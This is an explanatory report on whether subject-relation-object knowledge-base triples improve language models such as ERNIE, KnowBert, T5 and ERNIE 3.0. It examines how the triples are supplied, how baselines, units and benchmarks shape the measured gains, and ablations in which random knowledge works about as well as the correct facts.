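# Do knowledge bases of subject-relation-object triples improve large language models, and do the gains shrink with scale?

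## What is a knowledge base of triples, and how is a language model given one?

A knowledge base is a large store of facts that computer programs can search and combine. Many knowledge bases store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist) or (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or). Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their facts from ordinary text. Since 2019, researchers have tried to improve these models by also giving them triples, and many have reported gains. It is less clear whether the triples cause the gains, and whether the gains last as models grow.

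Triples form a network, because the object of one triple can be the subject of another. One triple might link Pulp Fiction to the Palme d'Or, and another might link the Palme d'Or to the Cannes Film Festival, which awards it. People therefore also call a knowledge base a knowledge graph. *Combining pre-trained language models and structured knowledge* (Colon-Hernandez, Havasi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines one as a set of triples (s, r, o), where s and o are entities and r is the label on the link between them. An entity is anything that can have its own entry, such as a film, a person or a prize.

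Most of the research uses Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that volunteers edit and anyone may reuse. Wikidata has over 120 million items (its word for entities), according to Wikimedia Enterprise. Every item and relation has an identifier, so "Douglas Adams is a human" is written as Q42 P31 Q5.

Counts of the facts in Wikidata vary with what is counted. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) gives about 1.62 billion statements at the start of 2025, a fifth of them with qualifiers, which are extra details such as the year of an award. BigDATAwire (2025) reported 16 billion triples, because the database software splits each statement into many smaller pieces for storage. *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) used a February 2026 snapshot with about 48 million entities and only 262 million facts linking one entity to another. About a third of all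 items are records of scholarly articles (Bluerasberry, 2026, *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*), so the total overstates how much general knowledge Wikidata holds. Two studies that both use Wikidata may be using stores that differ several times over in size.

A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next or fill a gap. It turns each token in the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that adjust them based on the surrounding tokens. The layers' computations depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers learned during training. One small version of Google's T5 has about 250 million parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion.

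Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model predicts missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text and the training program adjusts the parameters after every batch. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that uses examples of a particular task, such as questions with their answers. After training, the parameters hold a great many facts, but not as a list. Researchers test this knowledge with closed-book questions, which the model must answer without consulting a document or database.

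### Three routes for one fact

The most direct method is to turn the triple into training data. *SKILL* (Moiseev, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the source of the Pulp Fiction example, used a technique called masking. It gave T5 the text "Pulp Fiction, award received" with a blank in place of the object, and trained the model to fill in "Palme d'Or". Suppose the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 1%. The training program calculates the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, about 4.6, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. At a probability of 50%, the error would be about 0.7. After enough repetitions, the model completes the triple reliably, and the fact is stored in the parameters along with what the model learned from text. In some examples the blank replaces the subject instead, which leaves the answer less definite because many films have won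 the Palme d'Or.

Strings like these are not normal English, and a model that trains on nothing else may get worse at ordinary language. Moiseev and colleagues therefore mixed the triples half and half with web text. They also tried a corpus in which another model had rewritten the triples as sentences, so that this fact reads "Quentin Tarantino won the Palme d'Or in 1994 for Pulp Fiction". (The year is not part of the triple; Wikidata can hold it as a qualifier.) With either format, the model still has to learn to use the facts to answer ordinary questions, such as "Which prize did Pulp Fiction win at Cannes?", because people don't ask questions as triples with a blank. Fine-tuning on questions and answers helps it do so.

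Another approach leaves the text alone and adds a vector for the entity inside the network. The standard example is *ERNIE* (2019), from Tsinghua University (Baidu has a separate family of models with the same name). It starts from vectors that an older method, TransE, learns from the knowledge base alone, as Chen (2023), in *Large Knowledge Model*, explains. TransE gives every entity and every relation a vector, and adjusts them until, for each true triple, the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands close to the object's:

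s + r ≈ o

For example, if the vector for Pulp Fiction were (1, 2) and the vector for "award received" were (3, −1), the vector for the Palme d'Or would be near their sum, (4, 1). Real vectors are much longer. When a film has several awards, the same sum would have to match the vectors of all those awards, so training produces vectors that fit each award only approximately.

When the name "Pulp Fiction" appears in a text, ERNIE aligns the film's vector with the first token of the name, and layers partway through the network combine it with the vectors computed from the text. According to Colon-Hernandez and colleagues, extra layers in KnowBert, another system from 2019, compute a vector for the stretch of text that names the entity, add it to the model's ordinary vectors and pass the sum on. Both systems give the model a compressed summary of the film's place in the knowledge base, so the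 words "award received, Palme d'Or" don't have to be entered. Further training has to teach the network how to use this summary. Chen notes that the text vectors and the entity vectors come from separate training runs, so each can act as noise on the other. KEPLER avoids this problem by training a single network both to fill gaps in text and to fit triples.

Another method leaves the model unchanged and puts the triple in the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question. Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023) built a simple version in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*. Given "Which award did Pulp Fiction receive?", a program of this kind finds the film's name in the question, matches it to the right entry and fetches the triples attached to that entry. This often returns far too many triples, with more than 1,000 for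 27% of the questions in one benchmark. Most triples about an entity, such as its genre or publication date, are irrelevant to the question.

A separate model converts the question and each triple into vectors, and the program keeps only the few triples whose vectors are closest to the question's. It writes them above the question, one per line, under a note that introduces them as "facts in the form of the triple meaningful to answer the question". If the search works, one of the lines is (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or), and the language model only has to pick out the last part. If the search fails, the language model has to rely on its parameters, and the irrelevant lines may distract it.

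### What the routes cost

| Route | Training | Work per question | Updating a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the object | A long extra run | Nothing extra | More training |
| Adding an entity vector | One run for the vectors, another for the network that uses them | Match names to entities, fetch vectors, run extra layers | Recompute vectors, and possibly retrain the network |
| Writing the triple into the prompt | None | Search, rank, process a longer prompt | Edit the knowledge base |

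Masking can require a lot of training. Moiseev and colleagues trained their two smaller models for 500,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, enough to go through some 36 million triples about seven times. They cut the run to 100,000 steps for their largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, so that it would finish in a feasible time. After training, the model needs the same amount of computation to answer a question as before. Updating it is awkward, because if a film loses its prize, someone has to train the model again, and there is no single place in the parameters to check that the old fact has gone.

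When triples are supplied in the prompt, a correction to the knowledge base takes effect at the next question. Wikimedia Enterprise offers a live stream of every edit to Wikidata. This method also works with models whose parameters are not public, whereas only the developer can use the other two methods on such models.

The work per question varies widely. Looking up one film's award adds a few lines to the prompt. Chenene and colleagues tested models that explore Wikidata on their own, through repeated calls, to answer questions that chain several facts together. The median run on these multi-hop questions used between about 66,000 and 965,000 tokens, depending on the model and the software around it. The average cost per question, across easy and hard questions, was between half a cent and 19 cents.

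### How to measure a gain

The fairest measure of the gain from triples is the score with triples minus the score of the best comparable text-only model, meaning one with no triples in its training or its prompt. In the masking experiment, the model trained on triples also trained on a good deal of extra web text, so comparing it with the original T5 would attribute any effect of that text to the triples. Moiseev and colleagues therefore added a second baseline, a T5 trained further on the same amount of web text and no triples.

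Baek and colleagues filled the prompt with triples picked at random from those attached to the entities in the question. On one benchmark, these random triples raised the smallest model they tested from 7.0% to 21.6% correct. Some of the triples will have contained the answer by luck, and even the wrong ones probably helped by showing what an answer looks like. Researchers who compared their carefully chosen triples only with a prompt without triples would therefore credit their search method with an improvement that almost any triples about the right entity can produce.

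The cleanest comparison is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component, keep everything else the same and measure how far the score falls. This matters most when a new model changes several things at once. If it has triples but also more text and more parameters than its predecessor, its higher score is weak evidence that the triples helped until someone trains the same model without them. That second training run is expensive for a very large model.

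Then there is the choice of unit. The obvious one is percentage points. The alternative is the share of errors removed:

share of errors removed = (score with triples − score without) ÷ (100 − score without)

These can give quite different impressions of the same results. Here are three imaginary models:

| Model | Without triples | With triples | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
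| Small | 40% | 55% | 15 | 15 of 60, or 25% |
| Medium | 80% | 85% | 5 | 5 of 20, or 25% |
| Large | 96% | 97% | 1 | 1 of 4, or 25% |

The triples fix a quarter of the mistakes at every model size, but the gain in percentage points almost disappears in the large model because of a ceiling effect. A model that already scores 96% can gain at most four points. The reverse can also happen, with the gain in points staying constant while the share of errors removed grows. A gain of five points removes 8% of the errors when it takes a model from 40% to 45%, and half of them when it takes a model from 90% to 95%.

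Neither unit is right for every purpose. Points are what a user would notice, since they count how many more questions in a hundred get a correct answer. The share of errors is more informative about whether triples still supply something that the larger model lacks. A claim that gains "shrink with scale" is ambiguous until it comes with a unit. (A further yardstick, the equivalent size factor, is how many times larger a text-only model would have to be to match the gain.)

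Both units become unreliable near the ceiling. On a test of 1,000 questions, the large model's one-point gain is a net difference of ten questions, which could easily be chance. The real ceiling may also be below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes and go out of date. Moiseev and colleagues found a question about the largest supermarket chain in the UK for which the answer key said Aldi instead of Tesco. If two of the large model's four points of error came from such mistakes, the triples would have fixed half of the fixable errors, not a quarter.

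### Benchmarks built from a knowledge base

The source of the questions can matter as much as the unit. Researchers often generate questions from a knowledge base, because this takes little work and the answers come with it. Chenene and colleagues give the example of a motor race that one triple links to the Circuit de Monaco and another to the 1986 Formula One World Championship. A language model words such conditions as a question, and software checks that only one entity in the graph satisfies them. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can search a graph, which was their aim. But it guarantees that the knowledge base contains the answer and records the relations needed to find it. This gives a model with access to that knowledge base an unfair advantage if the aim is to find out whether triples make a model better at answering questions in general.

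MetaQA is a set of questions about films, based on WikiMovies, a small knowledge base of 134,741 triples. When Moiseev and colleagues trained a T5 model on WikiMovies, its score on the MetaQA questions that need only one triple rose from 24.5% to 71.5%. This is good evidence that a model can memorise triples and use them to answer questions, but because the questions were based on the same knowledge base, it is poor evidence of how much triples would help with questions from anywhere else.

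Testing a model on questions generated from the knowledge base can inflate the measured gain from triples. As a rough illustration, suppose that triples fix half of a model's errors on questions the knowledge base can answer, and none on other questions. A model that starts at 40% accuracy would gain 30 points on a benchmark generated from that knowledge base. It would gain only 9 points if the knowledge base covered 30% of the benchmark's questions and errors were equally common on covered and uncovered questions.

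Several benchmarks recur in this research. WikiHop consists of questions generated from Wikidata triples, and FreebaseQA pairs trivia questions with triples from Freebase, an older knowledge base that Wikidata has largely absorbed. TriviaQA and Natural Questions were written independently of Wikidata, and some of their questions fit no triple, such as one asking who joked, during a microphone test in 1984, about outlawing Russia (Ronald Reagan). Moiseev and colleagues reported improvements on WikiHop and FreebaseQA but no significant improvement on the full versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They attributed the difference to this mismatch between questions and triples.

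## How much did triples help the small models of 2019 to 2023, and was it the triples that helped?

The first systems to combine a knowledge base with a pretrained language model beat their text-only baselines by roughly two to five points on tests about people, places and other entities. Some of that lead disappeared when other teams trained the text-only models better. When researchers replaced the correct facts with random ones, most of the scores they checked barely changed.

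All of this work used models that are tiny by current standards. Most of the systems started from BERT, which Google released in 2018 in a base version with 110 million parameters and a large version with 336 million. BERT doesn't write answers, so researchers usually fine-tune it to choose labels.

Two kinds of labelling task dominate this research. In entity typing, the model gets a sentence with one name marked and has to choose what kind of thing the name refers to. Open Entity tests this with a few broad types, such as person or event, and FIGER with 113 finer ones. In relation classification, the sentence has two marked names and the model chooses the relation between them. TACRED offers 41 relations plus "no relation", and FewRel offers 80. Most of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall R (the share of the right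 labels that the model found):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

On Open Entity, BERT's precision of 76.4% and recall of 71.0% give an F1 of 73.6.

### How ERNIE and KnowBert add an entity to a sentence

The motivating example in *ERNIE* is a sentence about Bob Dylan writing "Blowin' in the Wind". The grammar doesn't show whether Dylan wrote a song or a book. A model with information about the title can label Dylan a songwriter and the relation between the two names "composer" instead of "author".

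ERNIE gets this information in several steps. A separate program, TAGME, finds the names in the sentence and matches them to Wikidata entries. ERNIE then looks up each entity's vector, a list of 100 numbers that TransE computed from a sample of 24 million triples. The first six layers of the network process the words alone. In each of the next six, the word vectors exchange information with one another, the entity vectors do the same, and a fusion step combines each entity's vector e with the vector w of the first token of its name:

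h = σ(W₁w + W₂e + b)

W₁ and W₂ are grids of parameters that convert the two vectors to the same length so they can be added, b is another list of parameters, and σ is a fixed function applied to each number. Two more grids turn the mixture h into a new word vector and a new entity vector for the next layer. For tokens with no matching entity, the formula omits the W₂e term.

ERNIE's new parameters start out random, and the rest come from BERT. The model then trains for one pass over English Wikipedia, on BERT's usual training tasks plus a new one. In the new task, the training program hides 15% of the links between names and entities and replaces another 5% with links to random entities. The model has to pick the right entity for each name from those in the passage. It has about 114 million parameters, slightly more than BERT.

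KnowBert does the matching inside the network. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, describe a unit that sits between two of BERT's last layers. A dictionary first lists the stretches of text that might be names, with up to 30 candidate entities for each. "Prince", for example, might be the musician or a king's son. The unit condenses the tokens of each stretch into a single vector s, and lets these vectors exchange information, so that a mention of an album can help to settle who Prince is. It then scores each candidate on how common that reading of the name is and how well the candidate's vector matches s. It discards low scorers, converts the remaining scores into weights p that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the candidates' vectors:

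s′ = s + p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

Finally, every word in the passage attends to all the stretches. For each word, the model computes a weight for every stretch and passes the word a weighted mixture of their vectors. A "he" two sentences later can therefore use the entry for Prince directly, whereas ERNIE adds an entity's vector only at the entity's name and relies on its other layers to spread it to other words.

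KnowBert is weak evidence for triples, though, because its vectors for named entities come from the text of Wikipedia descriptions, not from a graph. Peters and colleagues tried vectors made from Wikidata's relations in early experiments and saw no improvement. The only graph in KnowBert is WordNet, a dictionary that links the meanings of English words, and they added vectors computed from its definitions because the graph alone did worse.

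Their test of factual recall raises a similar doubt. They turned 90,000 Wikidata facts into sentences, hid the subject or the object, and averaged one divided by the right answer's rank among the model's guesses (so 1 for first place, 0.5 for second). BERT scored 0.09 and KnowBert 0.31. But a version of KnowBert with only WordNet scored 0.22, and when asked who a person's father is, it scored 0.40 to BERT's 0.15. WordNet has no relation for fathers, so that improvement can hardly have come from stored facts, and its actual cause isn't obvious.

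### The gains, and the baselines behind them

| System | Test | Text-only baseline | System's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | Open Entity, F1 | 73.6 (BERT base) | 75.6 | 2.0 |
| KnowBert | Open Entity, F1 | 73.6 (BERT base) | 76.1 | 2.5 |
| ERNIE | TACRED, F1 | 66.0 (BERT base) | 68.0 | 2.0 |
| KnowBert | TACRED, F1 | 70.1 (BERT large) | 71.5 | 1.4 |
| ERNIE | FewRel, F1 | 84.9 (BERT base) | 88.3 | 3.4 |
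| ERNIE | FIGER, accuracy | 52.0 (BERT base) | 57.2 | 5.2 |

These gains are specific to entities. On GLUE, a collection of general language tests, ERNIE and BERT scored about the same.

The TACRED results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. ERNIE scores two points higher than a BERT that its own team fine-tuned. Peters and colleagues list a score of 67.8 for another system that uses the same size of BERT, a different fine-tuning method and no knowledge base. ERNIE scores 0.2 points higher than that system.

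KnowBert's lead is more convincing. On TACRED, it scored 3.5 points more than ERNIE, which had the best earlier result on base-size BERT, and 1.4 more than the larger BERT. But a version of the larger BERT trained further on text with names linked to entities, without triples, matched KnowBert's score of 71.5. Peters and colleagues added the types of the two entities to each TACRED sentence, and they tried only one random seed (the starting point for the random choices in training) for this test. They ran no ablation, so we can't tell how much of the 3.5-point gain came from the knowledge base.

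Then the text-only models improved. RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, has BERT's design but was trained for longer on much more text. According to scores collected in *Ered* (Zhao, Ma and Lei, 2022), RoBERTa's base version reached 70.7 on TACRED, well above ERNIE. The large version reached 76.2 on Open Entity, level with KnowBert, although it is about three times the size.

Triples still helped the stronger model, but less. KEPLER, which trains one network on both text and triples, scored 72.0 on TACRED, 1.3 points more than RoBERTa base. Microsoft's K-Adapter leaves RoBERTa large unchanged and trains a few added layers to recognise the relations in sentences that express Wikidata triples. It gained 0.7 points on TACRED and 1.4 on Open Entity. Zhao and colleagues ran the Open Entity comparison themselves and found a gain of 0.7. The methods differ too much to measure how gains change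 with the strength of the model, but the results are consistent with the idea that triples help less when the text-only model is better.

LUKE, which uses no triples, did better than either. It continues RoBERTa's training on Wikipedia text with the entities marked, predicting hidden entities as well as hidden words. It scored 78.2 on Open Entity and 72.7 on TACRED. When Zhao and colleagues attached K-Adapter's trained layers to LUKE, its Open Entity score in their own runs fell from 77.6 to 77.4. They blame a mismatch between the two sets of vectors, which is plausible, since nobody had trained the parts to work together. Still, LUKE's results suggest that much of these systems' gains came from paying special attention to entities, which a model can learn to do from text.

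### Learning from swapped names

WKLM uses that idea. In *Pretrained Encyclopedia*, Xiong, Du and colleagues (2019) replaced some of the names in Wikipedia articles with others of the same type. For example, "Quentin Tarantino directed Pulp Fiction" might become "Quentin Tarantino directed Casablanca". The model has to decide whether each name is the original. The false sentence is grammatical and still names a film, so the model can't rely on grammar and has to learn which facts go together.

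The facts all come from the text. The program that constructs the exercise looks up each entity's type in Wikidata (through the relation "instance of") and takes alternative names from there too. So WKLM uses triples only to choose good wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues didn't test how much worse it would do with replacements of any type, so we don't know how much the type triples help.

On FIGER, WKLM raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.2%, a gain of 5.7 points over the BERT that Xiong and colleagues trained. ERNIE gained slightly less over its BERT, 5.2 points, and started lower. Xiong and colleagues trained their BERT for twice as many steps as Google did, and it scored 2.5 points higher on FIGER than the BERT in the ERNIE comparison. Measured against this stronger BERT, ERNIE's accuracy gain shrinks by about half. FIGER accuracy counts an answer only if every type is right. On an F1 score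 that gives credit for partly right answers, the text-only BERT reached 74.7 and ERNIE 73.4, so ERNIE's advantage disappears.

FIGER's test set is also small. It has 563 examples, and ERNIE's 5.2 points amount to 29 of them.

Xiong and colleagues ran a control that the ERNIE team did not. WKLM had trained for about a million extra steps on Wikipedia, so they also trained their BERT for a million extra steps on Wikipedia, without the swapped names. Quasar-T, like TriviaQA, is a set of trivia questions, and here the models could look for the answers in retrieved passages.

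| Model | TriviaQA, exact answers | Quasar-T, exact answers | FIGER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own BERT | 48.7 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| Own BERT, a million more steps | 52.0 | 42.3 | 54.2 |
| WKLM | 52.2 | 43.7 | 60.2 |

Additional training on text accounts for 3.3 of the 3.5 points WKLM gained on TriviaQA, a little over half of its gain on Quasar-T, and none of its gain on FIGER. Training on swapped names therefore taught the model something about what kind of thing each entity is. ERNIE also had an extra pass through Wikipedia, so its published gains include any improvement from that pass.

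### Random facts in place of the right ones

If a system works because it receives the right facts, the wrong facts should lower its score. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, tested this on ERNIE, KnowBert, LUKE and two other systems, across 12 datasets. They fine-tuned and tested each system with knowledge that matched the sentence, and again with knowledge picked at random from the same source. For some systems, they also tried replacing the knowledge with random numbers drawn from a bell curve. They repeated each experiment five times. K-BERT, in the table, inserts triples into the sentence, next to the names they concern.

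| System and test | Matched | Random | Noise | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 | 73.56 |
| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 | 92.5 |
| LUKE, reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 | – |
| KnowBert, word meanings (WiC) | 69.53 | 69.25 | – | – |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 87.87 | 85.62 | – | 84.89 |

On Open Entity, ERNIE did as well with random entities as with the right ones, and with pure noise it kept about 85% of its lead over BERT. The differences among the three conditions are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On TACRED, Fu and colleagues also switched a trained ERNIE's entity vectors at test time, and more than 99.6% of its answers stayed the same.

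Fu and colleagues hypothesise that a system with useless inputs can still beat BERT because the injected vectors act as a disturbance that stops the model from memorising its training examples. To support this, they found that matched knowledge, random knowledge and noise all narrowed the gap between ERNIE's error on training examples and its error on new ones.

A simpler possible explanation is that the lead came from pretraining. All three versions of ERNIE started from the same parameters, which had already been trained on Wikipedia with the correct entities attached, and scrambling the vectors afterwards wouldn't undo the effect of that training. The ablation in *ERNIE* gives this some support. On FewRel, the pretrained model scored 85.8 when fine-tuned without entity vectors, almost the same as the 85.6 that Fu and colleagues got with random ones. Wrong vectors were no better than none,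 so they can't have helped by acting as a useful disturbance. Both scores are still slightly above BERT's 84.9, and the extra pretraining is the obvious source of the difference.

This is the main limit of the experiment. It shows that these systems made almost no use of matched knowledge during fine-tuning on most tests, but not that triples are useless in pretraining, where Fu and colleagues themselves say injection has had some successes. They also took the BERT scores from earlier papers, and their own ERNIE runs on TACRED averaged about 64, two points below BERT and four below ERNIE's published score. They suspect errors in the dataset. Whatever the cause, ERNIE showed no gain over BERT in these runs, so they can't be used to test whether triples produce the gain.

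FewRel is the exception in the table, with matched entities beating random ones by 2.25 points, far more than the variation between runs. Fu and colleagues regard the result as risky because it may reflect a leak. The FewRel labels are Wikidata relations, and TransE makes s + r ≈ o, so a model could recover the relation by subtracting the subject's vector from the object's. In the earlier toy example, the Palme d'Or at (4, 1) minus Pulp Fiction at (1, 2) gives (3, −1), which is the vector for "award received".

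The ERNIE team anticipated part of this problem and deleted FewRel's facts from the graph before pretraining, which rules out a simple lookup. The subtraction could still work, because TransE tends to place similar entities near each other, so the difference between a film's vector and a prize's may point to "award received" even when that triple is missing. Whether to call this a leak is partly a matter of taste, since the graph does supply useful information, but FewRel tests for almost exactly the information the graph was built to provide.

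Fu and colleagues did find a difference when they replaced longer lists of facts with short notes on what each entity is, such as (Grumpy Cat, cat, animal). On FewRel, the model scored 87.3 with matched notes and 83.4 with random ones. Some of that gap is damage from the random notes, which pushed the model below BERT, while the matched notes put it 2.5 points above BERT. The subtraction trick can't explain this gain, because there is no relation vector to subtract. Types are also plainly relevant to relations, since only certain kinds of thing can win a prize or have a composer. On Open Entity, however, matched notes led by only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs, and on TACRED the scores with random notes varied so much that the comparison means little.

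A related experiment attached more and more triples to each name in the text. The difference between matched and random triples mostly shrank as the number grew. The useful facts, often about types, may have been lost among the others, which would explain why a whole neighbourhood of Wikidata facts helped so little.

### Broken graphs

ERNIE compresses the graph into vectors before the language model receives it. Other systems keep the graph and process the part relevant to a question, which should make individual triples easier to use. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested two of these systems, RN and MHGRN, on multiple-choice commonsense questions. The triples came from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). For each possible answer, BERT computes a vector from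 the question and the answer, a second network computes another from the part of ConceptNet around them, and a small classifier uses both vectors to score the answer. Earlier work had found that both systems beat text-only models.

Raman and colleagues trained the systems on the real graph, froze their parameters and then damaged the graph in five ways:

- exchanging the relations of randomly chosen triples
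- replacing a relation with the least plausible alternative
- reconnecting an entity to one that was not its neighbour
- deleting all but ten of the triples
- letting a program learn by trial and error which implausible relations it could insert while keeping the score high

Extensive changes to the graph could have little or no effect on the systems' scores. The same was true of systems that use a graph to recommend products. The trial-and-error method is designed to preserve the score, so its success alone would be weaker evidence, but simple damage to the graph could have the same result.

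This is strong evidence against the usual account of such systems, that they follow a sensible chain of facts from the question to the answer. RN and MHGRN assign weights to paths through the graph, and researchers had read the heaviest path as the reason for an answer. That reading is hard to justify if a nonsensical path works equally well.

Raman and colleagues corrupted the graph only after training, so the real graph may still have helped during training. Fu and colleagues used random knowledge in training as well and still saw no loss on most tests, though they worked with different systems. Together, the two experiments leave few ways that correct triples could have helped, other than in pretraining.

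Cui and Chen (2023) found something similar for knowledge written as plain sentences. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* studied a method that helps BERT recognise married couples by adding hints such as "o1 and o2 went on a honeymoon", with the two names filled in. They replaced words in the hints with random ones, turning "honeymoon" into "frog". When they fine-tuned the whole model, hints made entirely of random words worked about as well as the real ones. When they froze BERT's parameters, random hints did worse than real ones at spotting couples but still better than no hints. Cui and Chen think the extra words help mainly by giving the model more room to compute. If so, a system that adds triples to a sentence should have to beat one that adds the same number of meaningless tokens, and most early comparisons had no such baseline.

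### How many triples did the models absorb?

The remaining possibility is that triples help in pretraining, by making lasting changes to the parameters. Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, looked for such changes in ERNIE and K-Adapter. They trained a small network to convert each entity's vector in the original model into its vector in the enhanced one. The network could draw on the entity's own original vector and those of its neighbours in the graph, with weights that add up to one. They took the model to have absorbed a triple if the neighbour's weight passed a threshold of 0.1. The triple (Adam Smith, place of birth, Kirkcaldy) just passed, because Kirkcaldy's vector had a weight of 0.108 in producing Adam Smith's new one.

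By this measure K-Adapter had absorbed 29% of its triples. It had taken in almost no dates, with less than 0.01% of birth and death dates passing the threshold. Seeing a triple expressed in more sentences didn't help either: the correlation between the number of sentences and the weight was −0.006. Hou and colleagues put ERNIE's share of triples in the same range, between 20% and 30%. Their detailed tables for ERNIE count entities instead, and one gives 62% as absorbed where another gives 68%. (The raw counts support 68%.)

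The method gives stable answers, unlike simpler probes. But the 29% is probably too low. The weights for each entity add up to one, so no more than nine of its neighbours can have a weight above 0.1. If an entity has thousands of links, as China does, nearly all of them must fall below that threshold, whatever the model has learned. This may explain much of the finding that K-Adapter absorbed only 0.12% of triples with the relation "country". It doesn't explain the dates so easily, because their weights were practically zero. The weight for Barack Obama's date of birth had thirty zeros after the decimal point.

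Hou and colleagues checked their measure by retraining the systems with only the knowledge it had marked as absorbed. For K-Adapter, this meant discarding 90% of the training sentences. Its F1 score went from 75.94 to 75.95 on Open Entity and from 76.69 to 76.59 on FIGER. With about a third of its entity vectors removed, ERNIE rose from 73.2 to 74.6 on Open Entity and fell from 71.1 to 70.6 on FIGER. When they discarded the absorbed knowledge instead, the results on FIGER were worse.

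So the volume of triples mattered very little, and any benefit came from a small part of the training data. Some evidence does suggest that the triples helped. ERNIE scored almost 23 points lower on the Open Entity examples that involve none of the entities it had learned than on the full test. But those examples may be harder for any model, and K-Adapter's score fell by only 0.35 points in the equivalent comparison.

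A bigger difficulty is that the triples may not have raised scores much in these runs. Hou and colleagues trained both systems themselves, using one hardware set-up for every test instead of the best one for each. Even with all their triples, ERNIE and K-Adapter both scored lower on Open Entity and FIGER than other teams had reported for plain BERT and plain RoBERTa. The triples may still have helped, since the same set-up may also have held back the text-only models. But the results do mean that a change in training conditions could shift scores by as much as the triples were supposed to add.

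## What do ERNIE 3.0's results against PanGu-α and GPT-3 show?

In 2021 the Chinese search company Baidu trained two very large models on text and triples together. Both scored higher than text-only models of similar size on Chinese questions about facts. On one test, the lead fell from about 21 points near 10 billion parameters to about 5 points near 250 billion. The models differed in so many other ways that we can't tell from the scores how much the triples contributed at either size, even though the falling lead looks like a gain that shrinks with scale.

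ERNIE 3.0 came out in July 2021 with 10 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as the base version of BERT. ERNIE 3.0 Titan followed in December with 260 billion. (Neither is a version of Tsinghua's ERNIE.)

### Pairing triples with sentences

ERNIE 3.0 has a shared network of 48 layers and two much smaller networks on top of it, one for understanding text and one for writing it. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes several training tasks that run side by side. The writing network predicts the next word of a document. The understanding network fills in hidden names and phrases, puts shuffled pieces of a paragraph back in order, and predicts whether two sentences come from the same place. One more task, "universal knowledge-text prediction", uses the triples.

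To prepare this exercise, a program finds triples that have an encyclopedia article's title as their subject or object, and keeps those whose two entities appear in the same sentence of the article. From an article on Pulp Fiction, it might pair (Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or) with the sentence "Pulp Fiction won the Palme d'Or in 1994". It then hides either the relation in the triple or some of the words in the sentence, and the model has to fill the gap. The model can predict a hidden "award received" from "won", or use "award received" as a strong hint when "won" is hidden.

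Some pairs will be wrong. A sentence about critics who thought Pulp Fiction didn't deserve the Palme d'Or also contains both names, and the program can't detect that it expresses a different relation.

ERNIE 3.0's triples probably add few facts that its training text lacks. Each triple comes with an encyclopedia sentence that usually states the same fact, and encyclopedias are also part of the model's ordinary training text. The triple adds an explicit name for the relation and repeats the fact.

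The exercise also requires little recall. When the relation is missing, both entities are visible. When the hidden words include "Palme d'Or", the model can copy them from the triple next to the sentence. By contrast, the model in Moiseev and colleagues' T5 experiment had to produce the missing entity from its parameters. Baidu's exercise seems better suited to teaching a model to recognise relations than to teaching it facts for closed-book questions, although the model may well retain some facts.

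The writing network may have learned facts from the graph more directly. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) give "The capital of China is Beijing" as an example of text constructed from the knowledge graph, and note that Titan tends to produce such sentences when asked for something short. Titan must therefore have seen many of them in training. Predicting "Beijing" at the end of that sentence is close to answering a closed-book question.

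Titan uses the same design and corpus as ERNIE 3.0 but has a larger shared network. Its developers also trained it to distinguish original text from text that ERNIE 3.0 generated, and to produce text with a given topic, tone or length.

The knowledge base was a source of training data for both models, and anything they learned from it is in their parameters. Neither model looks anything up when it answers. Clark (2022), in issue 279 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, mistakenly described ERNIE 3.0 as a model that "can use an external knowledge base" to answer more accurately.

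Clark also mentions that ERNIE 3.0 had topped SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tests. That result is poor evidence for triples because Baidu trained a separate English version for it, and the five collections that Sun and colleagues list as that version's training corpus, such as Wikipedia and news articles, are all text.

### How much of the training data was triples?

Baidu's knowledge graph holds more than 50 million facts but is a tiny part of the corpus. Sun and colleagues list the number of tokens from each source and a multiplier, the number of times they repeated that source. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

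| Source | Tokens (billions) | Multiplier | After repetition (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus of the earlier ERNIE 2.0, including encyclopedias | 17.8 | 20 | 356.0 | 29.2% |
| Web pages | 314.7 | 1 | 314.7 | 25.9% |
| Baidu's search and community sites | 42.4 | 7 | 296.8 | 24.4% |
| Long questions and answers | 33.8 | 3 | 101.4 | 8.3% |
| Novels | 96.4 | 1 | 96.4 | 7.9% |
| Medical and legal text | 34.0 | 1 | 34.0 | 2.8% |
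| Knowledge graph | 0.7 | 10 | 7.0 | 0.6% |
| Financial text | 0.6 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.5% |
| Short questions and answers | 0.1 | 40 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
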